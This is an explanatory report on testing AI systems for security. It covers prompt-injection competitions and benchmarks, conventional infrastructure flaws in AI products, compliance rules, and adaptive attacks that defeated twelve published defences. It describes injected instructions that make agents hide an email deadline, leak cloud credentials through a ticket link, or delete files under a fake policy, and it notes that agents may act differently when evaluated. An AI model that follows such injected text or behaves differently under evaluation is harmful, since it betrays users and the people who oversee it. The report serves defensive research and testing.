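*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, which covered only indirect injection and set a harder task. The attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep every sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so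 the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are successes per attempt, while the previous year's 27.1% was successes per session, so they are not directly comparable. Measured per attempt, the success rate was a little over 3% in both competitions. Even this comparison is rough, because the first competition mixed direct and indirect attacks and the second usually required concealment. The results therefore cannot show whether agents became safer between the two competitions.

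Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so contestants who persisted kept succeeding. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best record, but contestants still beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The researchers later reran 44 of the attacks that had worked on it, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One attack template, built on the claim that the agent is inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds something similar could try it on many companies' assistants with little extra effort.

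Contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that most real attackers lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn. The study's co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which all had models in the competition, but contestants did not know which model was which, making favouritism harder.

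### Whether newer models have solved the problem

By late 2026 every model in those competitions is out of date, and newer ones resist attacks better. Developers report their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external benchmark for prompt injection. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection.

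Figures from outside the developers show the same pattern. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, using attacks based on ones the company's researchers have found. Attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6% on its newer GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of all, at 2.4%. PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises that its attacks succeed against leading models more often than those in other benchmarks, so it has no reason to make the models look safer than they are.

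The improvement is uneven. Attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, the same rate as against Claude Opus 5 from July. The rate was 31.4% for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and rose to 50.0% for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro. Across the 21 models in PromptArmor's original comparison, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. A retailer that picks a cheaper or older model for its assistant may get little benefit from the progress in the best models. The margins of error are also wide, and the true rate behind the 2.4% figure could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 5%.

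A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The technology news site VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

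If every attempt had carried the same independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would have been almost certain to succeed within 30 tries. The real rate rose more slowly, which suggests that in some cases the attack would fail however often it was repeated. That is encouraging, but the attack still succeeded in more than half of the cases with the safeguards on. An attacker might also be able to send a busy support desk 200 slightly different tickets over a month without being noticed.

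Results also depend heavily on where the attack arrives. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment with no extra safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for injections typed into a chat and higher rates for attacks that came through tools and outside content. The retailer's assistant reads tickets, searches documents and issues refunds, and no system card covers that combination.

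Even an attack success rate of zero applies only to the attacks in the test. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) describes a commissioned test in which none of the injections worked on Anthropic's coding agent, and a researcher who then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero by adapting to them.

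A low score can also mean that the agent is weak. Zhu and Yang warn that such an agent may seem safe because it cannot complete the attacker's task, just as it cannot complete many of its user's tasks. They recommend judging an agent's usefulness and risk together. Otherwise the retailer might choose an assistant for its security record and then find that it can't issue legitimate refunds.

It is still disputed whether any model can ever resist every injection. In the meantime, no developer's figure can replace testing an attack on the retailer's own assistant. This is a good reason to hire testers who understand prompt injection, but little reason to exclude the refund service and the order database from their tests.

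## The case for testing AI systems together with the cloud and servers beneath them

An attacker who wants the retailer's order records does not need to deceive the assistant if the order database is open to the internet. Some security specialists therefore think prompt injection gets too much attention. They believe most of the damaging routes into an AI deployment are ones intruders already use against other software, such as a service that asks for no password, a cloud account with too many permissions, an unpatched component, an open storage folder or a stolen login token. If they are right, a company that buys only an AI test is checking for the less likely kind of attack.

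Akamai, which sells network defences, says that teams often put experimental tools for building AI agents into service without a firewall or any separation from the rest of the network. It calls for "a return to foundational security protocols".

### An old video program inside an AI product

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one that processed users' videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video. The testers scanned the services behind the product, then uploaded a malicious video file. When FFmpeg opened the file, it sent requests to internal addresses that the testers could not reach themselves, an attack called server-side request forgery. The replies revealed details of internal systems.

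The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The attack did not involve the AI model, so testers who only tried to mislead the model would have missed the vulnerability. A routine check for outdated components would have found the old version.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. One new risk is indirect prompt injection, which the team has used in several tests to extract private data. Existing risks can grow because agents hold extra privileges or because of how AI products handle data. For example, researchers found they could reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the length of each token as it was sent. The weakness was in how the answers were sent, not in the model, and the remedy was a safer way of sending them.

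Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a simpler case of amplification, in which a researcher found databases that anyone could open. Leaving a database open is a familiar mistake, but these held people's voice recordings because the operator logged every interaction. A criminal could have used the recordings to clone voices.

The Microsoft team warns that attacks that work on a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore the product's filters, databases and cloud resources will probably miss important weaknesses. But the study does not count findings by type, and only one of its five detailed cases, the FFmpeg flaw, is conventional. The others concern model behaviour, such as gender bias in generated pictures. The study therefore supports testing the whole product, but it does not show that conventional flaws are the most likely way for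 attackers to get in.

### The database behind McKinsey's assistant

The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal assistant called Lilli, which more than 43,000 employees can use to analyse documents and search the firm's research. On 28 February 2026 the security start-up CodeWall directed an AI agent at Lilli, with no login or inside knowledge. McKinsey had not ordered a test, and CodeWall relied on the firm's public policy for reporting flaws. The agent got in through an ordinary web flaw.

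The attack described in CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* began with finding the documentation for Lilli's programming interface on the open internet. It listed more than 200 endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests), 22 of which required no login. One of these saved users' searches to the database. The programmers had kept the search text separate from the database command, which normally prevents SQL injection, but the code copied the names of the data fields straight into the command.

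The agent put its own database code into those names. Each error message revealed a little more about how the command was built, and after fifteen rounds the database began to return live data. Within two hours the agent could read and change the whole production database.

CodeWall says the data within reach included 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The database also contained Lilli's system prompts, which are the assistant's instructions. An intruder could have rewritten them with a single command, without using prompt injection, perhaps telling Lilli to disclose internal data or make subtle changes to consultants' financial models.

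McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints by 2 March. According to BeyondMachines' *Autonomous Agent Exploits SQL Injection in McKinsey AI Platform Lilli*, McKinsey said an outside forensic investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. CodeWall says it looked only at what it needed to confirm the flaws, so its totals describe what an intruder could have taken. The consulting firm Milliman writes that the agent extracted all 46.5 million messages, but CodeWall's account does not support this.

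Michael D'Angelo, co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, examined the public evidence in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. He classifies the incident as a failure of application security and notes that CodeWall did not publish its exact requests, so outsiders cannot check every detail of the attack.

A manual test of the web application would very likely have found the open endpoints, since trying each one without a login is a basic step. CodeWall, which sells an alternative to automated scanners, says that McKinsey's own scanners found nothing in more than two years and that ZAP, a free scanner, also missed the injection flaw. CodeWall attributes the miss to the flaw's unusual position in the field names, which is plausible, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* gives the same explanation. An AI red team working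 through Lilli's chat window would have had little chance of finding the injection flaw.

### Software that runs and builds AI systems

Many AI systems run on NVIDIA's graphics processors, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets programs inside containers use them. A container is supposed to isolate its program from the rest of the machine. *NVIDIAScape*, a July 2025 disclosure by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how an attacker could break out of a container. The toolkit runs small setup programs with high privileges when it starts a container, and a specially prepared container could make it run the attacker's code as well, giving the attacker full control of the machine.

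SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* explains how an attacker could exploit the flaw on a cloud service that several customers share. The attacker uploads a container built from three lines of setup text and a malicious library, takes over the machine, and can then reach other customers' data and AI models. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, a widely used scale.

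That score measures how bad an attack would be, not whether attacks have happened. An American government assessment from 18 July 2025 lists no exploitation of the flaw. It appears in the flaw's public record at MITRE, which runs the main catalogue of software flaws. To use the flaw, an attacker needs a way to run a container on the machine. On a shared cloud service that may require only a customer account, but inside a company the attacker would first have to break in some other way.

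Once Wiz published the flaw, a scan for outdated versions could find it. Before that, an ordinary penetration test would probably have missed it, because finding an unknown flaw in a supplier's product takes a separate research project. An AI red team would have seen no sign of it, since the model gives the same answers on a vulnerable machine as on a patched one. Our retailer rents its model, so the provider has to install the patch. A company that runs models on its own machines has to install the patch itself, and should include those machines in its infrastructure test.

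Attackers have repeatedly exploited flaws in Langflow, a free tool from IBM for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. The retailer's engineers could have built the support assistant with it. On 17 March 2026, Langflow's developers published a warning about one such flaw. Langflow deliberately let visitors run public agents without logging in, but it also accepted code from those visitors, so an attacker could run code on the server with a single request.

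The security company Sysdig set up decoy servers running Langflow to observe attacks. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack arrived about 20 hours after the warning, before anyone had published a ready-made exploit. The first attackers only checked that the flaw worked. Later ones searched for files and copied the server's settings, which in a typical installation include keys for cloud accounts, databases and AI providers. An attacker can use these keys to move from the Langflow server directly into the company's other systems. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reported that the American cyber security agency CISA soon added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

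The March flaw was one of many. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck count one Langflow flaw known to have been exploited before 2026 and eleven more since. VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on its own decoys through three of the flaws. Two of the intruders got in without having to deceive a model. One installed a program that collected passwords and keys. The other used the server to mine cryptocurrency, switched off its security logging and began scanning for new targets.

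These numbers show that criminals attack AI tools through ordinary flaws. They do not measure how often criminals choose those flaws over prompt injection, because an exposed decoy with a known weakness mainly attracts people scanning for that weakness. VulnCheck also found only hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet, so the number of companies at risk may be much smaller than the number of attacks suggests.

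An annual penetration test or a quarterly scan would probably have come too late to catch a flaw that attackers exploited within a day. But months earlier, a tester could have found the conditions that made the flaw dangerous: a Langflow server open to the internet, with no separate login in front of it and valuable keys stored inside. Sysdig warns that companies often deploy such tools outside their standard security reviews, so the server might not be on anyone's test list.

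Scanning would have helped more with a later flaw, which let anyone download the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker with that key can forge a token and log in as someone else. According to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), attackers at 275 internet addresses tried to use the flaw between 19 and 31 August. A free scanner had checked for it since 13 July, so a company that scanned in July and installed the update would have been safe from it.

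### The route through a supplier

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered internal systems at the AI developer Anthropic. The agents exploited flaws in sales and administration software that Anthropic buys from other companies. According to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), they found a way in after less than twelve hours and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

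Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed how serious it was. According to 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic said the researchers had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they saw some business contact details and basic account records, but no customer conversations with Claude, AI system code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

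Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some rules of its programme for outside researchers and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the *Washington Post*'s request. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but also said that connected third-party software was a huge problem for everyone.

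The twelve hours cover only the successful part of the attempt. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking the company's own software without success. If so, the attackers got in through suppliers after a direct attack failed. This is useful evidence that attackers will switch to whichever route is easier, but weaker evidence about AI deployments, because Cathedral broke into an AI company's office systems rather than an assistant.

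To find this route, a test would have had to include the suppliers' software and its access to Anthropic's systems. A test of Claude, or of only the servers Anthropic runs, would have missed it. The suppliers would have had to agree to any attack on their products, but a company can review the permissions it has given those products without asking anyone.

A supplier's breach can also help attackers find a model. Tom's Hardware reports that a group reached Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos by guessing its online location. The group did not have to get past the model's safeguards to gain access. It had learned Anthropic's naming conventions from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. Mercor's attackers had got in through an open-source tool.

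### A path through the retailer's AI, cloud and servers

Separate tests can miss an attack that uses a minor weakness in each layer. Suppose the retailer has closed its order database to outside connections and installed every update. Its assistant has a tool that opens links in tickets, so that customers can send photographs of damaged goods. The tool runs on a rented cloud machine, where programs can collect temporary credentials from an internal web address. The retailer has not switched to a newer setting that requires an extra step a simple link cannot perform.

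The credentials carry the permissions of the machine's cloud role. An engineer once gave that role permission to run maintenance commands on the retailer's other machines, and nobody removed it.

An attacker files a ticket about a cracked kettle. The attacker includes a link to the internal address instead of a photograph, and asks the assistant to copy whatever text it finds there into the reply "to confirm the upload". The assistant opens the link and emails the credentials to the attacker, who uses them to send a maintenance command to the machine that holds the order database. The command copies every order to a server elsewhere. The network rules do not block it because it arrives through the cloud provider's own management service.

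The retailer may have paid for three tests and still have this problem:

| Test | What the testers notice | Why they do not treat it as serious |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | The assistant opens any link in a ticket | Their test copy runs on a machine with no cloud role, so the internal address returns nothing useful |
| Cloud | The role can run commands on other machines | They see no way for an outsider to get its credentials |
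| Servers | The database machine is up to date and refuses outside connections | The management service belongs to the cloud account, which is outside their scope |

Each team made a reasonable judgement about its own part, but the AI testers needed to know about the cloud role, and the cloud testers needed to know that the assistant would open any link. A single contract would not fix this if three specialists still worked alone and only combined their reports at the end. The retailer would do better to give one team a goal, such as copying the order database starting from the public ticket form, and permission to follow each weakness into the next layer.

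Microsoft's testers followed such a path in a real product. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how the team first used prompts in languages with little training data to discover the names of the product's internal functions. The team then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, ran the script, and extracted private user data. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also combined a prompt injection with an ordinary weakness in a web service.

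Langflow also had a flaw that spanned the AI and server layers. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) covers a security bulletin that IBM published on 28 October. A user with a low-level account could get Langflow's built-in assistant to write and submit code containing commands for the server's operating system. An AI tester might see only an assistant writing unsuitable code, and a server tester might never open the assistant. But the same bulletin lists two more severe flaws that needed no account. These ordinary flaws were more urgent on that server, because an attacker would have had little reason to bother with the assistant.

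### The risk that generalists skip the AI layer

A combined test can also fail if the testers give the AI system too little attention. Penetration testers have a fixed number of days, and many have spent their careers on networks and web applications. Under time pressure, such a tester might type a few well-known hostile prompts into the retailer's assistant, see it refuse and return to the servers. The report would then list the AI system as tested. The shortage of AI security skills that Pentera's executives reported makes this more likely.

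A few refused prompts can make an AI system look safer than it is. Milliman describes testers attacking a guardrail, a filter meant to keep an AI agent within its permitted uses. The guardrail relied on a single check of each message's topic, and the testers got past it in almost every category of OWASP's list. A generalist who asked the agent for something plainly off-topic could have seen the filter work and recorded it as an effective control. Milliman recommends red teaming before any agent goes into production.

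Milliman introduces this advice with the Lilli intrusion, but better guardrails would not have stopped it, because CodeWall's agent got in through an open endpoint and never had to get past the model. Milliman's other opening example fits the advice better. About two years earlier, someone had talked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a $58,000 car, which patched servers and a well-protected database would not have prevented.

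Published incidents probably also make ordinary flaws look more dominant than they are. A flaw in Langflow gets a catalogue number and a severity score, and companies can set up decoys to count attacks on it. Successful prompt injections are harder to notice and count, especially for companies that rely on general security tools.

The retailer could reduce the risk by reserving part of a combined test for someone with experience of prompt injection and having that person work with the cloud and server testers. In the kettle attack, the AI specialist would write the ticket that makes the assistant reveal the credentials, and a colleague who knows cloud systems would recognise what those credentials can do.

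## Testing required by laws, standards, customers and insurers

A company may test an AI system simply because a regulator, card company, customer or insurer asks for a test report, whatever its own view of the risk from prompt injection. As of December 2026, most binding rules on penetration testing apply to AI systems only as software, and most rules that name AI are voluntary or not yet in force.

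### Older duties for servers and cloud systems

In their contracts with banks and card companies, businesses that store or process payment card data agree to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Requirement 11.4 of the standard says they must run penetration tests from inside and outside their network at least once every 12 months, and again after any significant change. They can use their own staff if the testers are qualified and independent of the team that runs the systems. They must fix any exploitable weaknesses they find and repeat the test. A cloud provider that hosts many customers must either show them evidence of its own tests or let them run their own.

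Requirement 11.4 does not mention AI. It covers an AI system only if that system handles card data or could affect the security of systems that do. If the retailer's refund tool connects to a database of card numbers, the support assistant is in scope. If the tool only sends an order number to an outside payment company, the retailer may be able to exclude the assistant. Testers must also look for injection flaws in applications. An assessor could stretch that category to include prompt injection, but the standard's examples are database commands and similar code.

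The EU's financial resilience law, DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. All but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year, and penetration testing is one of several permitted methods. Regulators also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The testers first study which groups are likely to attack the firm, then imitate their attacks on its live systems for at least twelve weeks. The largest banks must hire outside testers, and other firms that use their own staff must bring in outsiders for every third test.

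DORA's testing rules do not name AI either, but they define the scope by business function, such as payments, and can include suppliers' systems. If a bank's AI assistant can move customers' money, it belongs in the same test as the cloud services and servers behind it. This makes DORA the strongest legal reason to test them together. But the testers copy the methods of known attackers. If those attackers mostly steal passwords, the testers will probably do the same and may ignore the assistant.

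### The postponed duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The article lists attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors, and requires measures against them where appropriate. It does not mention penetration tests. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release but sets no fixed interval for later tests. For most stand-alone systems, providers can check their own compliance.

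These requirements do not yet apply to high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* says that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

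Many AI systems will never fall under Article 15. The stand-alone high-risk category covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An assistant that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but the retailer's support assistant almost certainly would not be.

One testing duty in the Act has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. This testing covers the model that the retailer rents, but not the instructions, tools and accounts that the retailer added to it.

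### The British code and the European standard

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security in January 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the European standards body ETSI then based its standard EN 304 223 on the code, and also drew on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

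The ETSI standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers "shall" ensure that the systems they release "have been tested as part of a security assessment process". Operators, the organisations that deploy a system, "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed". The retailer built its own assistant, so it has both duties. It must also rerun evaluations on any released model it plans to use, so it cannot rely on the provider's published attack success rates alone.

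Other ETSI provisions are weaker. ETSI says only that companies "should" use independent testers with relevant skills and that developers "should" test again after a major update. It does not specify how often to test or which attacks to try. Under these provisions alone, the retailer could launch its assistant after typing in twenty hostile tickets and recording the answers, although ETSI publishes separate guidance on assessing compliance.

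ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This made it an official standard across Europe, but companies still follow it by choice or because a contract requires it.

### Guidance on agents from the Five Eyes agencies

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends sandbox tests and red teaming before an agent goes into production. It also recommends regular security assessments once the agent is running, including penetration tests and red team exercises "specifically targeting agentic behaviours", but does not define "regular". In July, the Australian Signals Directorate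 (2026) repeated the recommendation for regular red teaming and adversarial testing.

The agencies also want organisations to manage AI security within existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems run on software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. This can be reconciled with Cobalt's advice to treat AI testing as a distinct discipline, since the agencies still ask for tests designed for AI agents. An organisation could follow both by putting AI specialists on its ordinary security tests.

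One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios shows why they want a wide scope. A company has an agent that handles customer support tickets and looks up account information. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its permissions. An attacker takes over the component, uses permissions that the agent checked only at start-up, and then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A test that only sent hostile messages to the support agent would miss this route.

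The guidance is advisory and carries no penalty for not following it, but it may still influence what regulators and courts expect. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts rising compliance expectations and advises companies to keep records they could defend later.

### NIST's unfinished profile

NIST is adapting its widely used Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes for organisations, to AI. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, gives each outcome a priority from 1 (highest) to 3 for securing AI systems. Finding and recording vulnerabilities is priority 1 because AI brings new kinds of weakness, such as susceptibility to hostile inputs. Learning from security tests and exercises, including AI red teaming, is priority 3.

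NIST warns that the outcome's priority 3 rating, labelled "Foundational", does not mean low priority. For this outcome, it says only that standard cyber security practices apply and refers to its existing catalogue of controls, which includes penetration testing. It also says that organisations cannot always predict the effect of changing a model without making the change and testing the result, which is a good reason to retest. The draft also recommends AI-assisted penetration testing tools for companies that want to keep up with attackers who use AI, but that advice is about using AI to run tests, not about testing AI systems.

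The profile is unfinished. Public comments closed in January 2026, and the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile was renamed after an executive order of September 2026 told American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST also renamed its project for adapting the control catalogue to AI, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

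On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. It is meant to give later guides on assessing AI security a common vocabulary. American organisations therefore have a growing set of terms and priorities from NIST, but no finished profile to test against. The consulting firm KPMG thinks even a voluntary profile could become a benchmark for regulators (*NIST draft cybersecurity framework for AI*, 2026).

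| Rule or guidance | Who tests | What they test and how often | Names AI? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 11.4 | Businesses that handle card data | Card systems, every year and after significant changes | No | Binding by contract |
| DORA | Financial firms | Systems behind critical functions every year; threat-led tests of selected firms about every three years | No | In force |
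| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | The system before release; no fixed interval | Yes | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| British code and ETSI standard | Developers and operators | The system before release and deployment; retest recommended after major updates | Yes | Published, voluntary |
| Five Eyes guidance | Developers, vendors and operators | Agents before production and "regularly" afterwards | Yes | Published, advisory |
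| NIST profile | Any organisation that adopts it | Security tests, including AI red teaming; no interval | Yes | Preliminary draft |

### Customers and insurers

A customer can make a voluntary standard compulsory for its suppliers by writing it into a contract. A company that follows ETSI's standard must carry out due diligence on any outside provider it works with, and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. If a supermarket chain adopted the standard, for example, the small firm that built its chatbot might have to produce a test report to keep the contract.

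Purchasing departments rarely publish what they ask of suppliers, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

The only evidence on insurers is Pentera's survey, in which 44% of executives said their insurer requires proof of penetration testing of AI systems. If that is accurate, insurance is already a more common reason to test AI than any law that mentions AI. But the figure is based on executives' answers, not the wording of their policies. Some may have been thinking of an insurer's general question about penetration testing and assumed that it included AI.

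Companies have good reason to answer insurers' questions carefully. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer. Travelers argued that the company had misstated in its application how it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The company agreed to the cancellation. A company that tells its insurer it tests its AI systems, when it has tested only one of them, could face a similar dispute when it makes a claim.

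### Whether required tests are worth having

Security specialists often complain that compliance tests are narrow and happen only once a year. A company that needs a report for its card assessor has an incentive to keep the scope small and hire the cheapest acceptable tester. The retailer could pass its PCI DSS test every year without anyone testing how the assistant handles a hostile ticket.

A yearly schedule suits AI systems poorly. Within a month of the test, the model provider may release a new version, and staff may rewrite the system prompt or connect another tool. PCI DSS requires a new test after a significant change, but a retailer may not consider a new sentence in the system prompt significant. NIST warns that even small changes to an AI system may introduce risks that nobody can predict.

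This criticism applies less to the newer rules, which set no yearly schedule. Their weakness is that a company can test once before launch and put off the next test indefinitely, whereas a fixed date would at least require it to test again.

Test methods for AI agents would still be immature even under better rules. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that some agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. They say these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A certificate based on these tests should therefore carry less weight than one for a patched server, where testers can check most of the known flaws directly.

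Supporters of mandatory testing usually argue that many systems would otherwise not be tested at all. The British government's survey supports this, since only 13% of businesses had carried out any penetration testing in the previous year. The survey does not prove that mandatory tests would be good ones, and a small shop with no sensitive systems may be right to skip them. But a company that has never tested its AI assistant would learn something even from a narrow test, such as whether the refund service accepts requests without a password. PCI DSS also requires the company to fix the vulnerabilities that testers exploit and then test again, while ETSI's testing provisions call only for developers to share their findings with operators.

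## The case for limiting what an AI system can do instead of relying on tests

Testing can find weaknesses in an AI system but cannot prove that none remain. Some security specialists therefore want organisations to assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, and to spend first on containment so that deceiving it achieves little. The NCSC, which also approves penetration testers, has made one of the clearest statements of this view.

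In December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He writes that SQL injection has a complete technical remedy but prompt injection may never have one, so it is dangerous to assume the two attacks are alike, as many web security specialists do.

### Why a database can separate instructions from data

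The retailer's order search uses a parameterised query, the remedy for SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with an empty slot for the customer's text. The database parses the command before it fills the slot, so it never runs the text as code.

This remedy doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing a new one. A reviewer can read the code and check that every command uses slots. Programmers have to apply the remedy everywhere, though, and McKinsey's programmers missed the field names. Still, David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

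A language model receives instructions and data as one text, with no separate slot for data. Labels and training do not enforce the difference, and blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. A reviewer therefore has no line of code to check, and a tester can try only a sample of the unlimited possible texts.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the person using it and can be tricked into using those rights on that person's behalf. The retailer's assistant fits the description because it can issue refunds and a customer cannot. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks organisations can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less harmful, and that they may need to avoid using a model where they cannot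 tolerate the remaining risk.

This is a judgement about current models, which David C words as a "good chance", and it doesn't prove that the same will be true of all future ones. It has held up so far. In June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

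*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental support for this view. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

The researchers used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. The attacker writes hostile texts, tries them on the defended system, scores each one and uses the best to write the next batch. The researchers automated this loop in three ways. One used the defended model's internal calculations to work out which words to change. Another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding its successes. The third had a language model produce variations on the most successful attacks. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

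For each defence they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. These are the results for eight of the defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
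| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

The attacks also got past StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case the researchers tried. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly aim to stop users getting forbidden answers from a model. Attacks succeeded up to 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

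Earlier tests had made some of these defences look very strong. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. But the defences' developers could study old attacks, and sometimes trained their models on similar ones. A defence can therefore block familiar texts and still miss a new one. One successful attack was a note claiming that, under a new company policy, anyone who reschedules a meeting must delete a certain temporary file. Such a note is hard for a filter to detect because a real company might have that policy.

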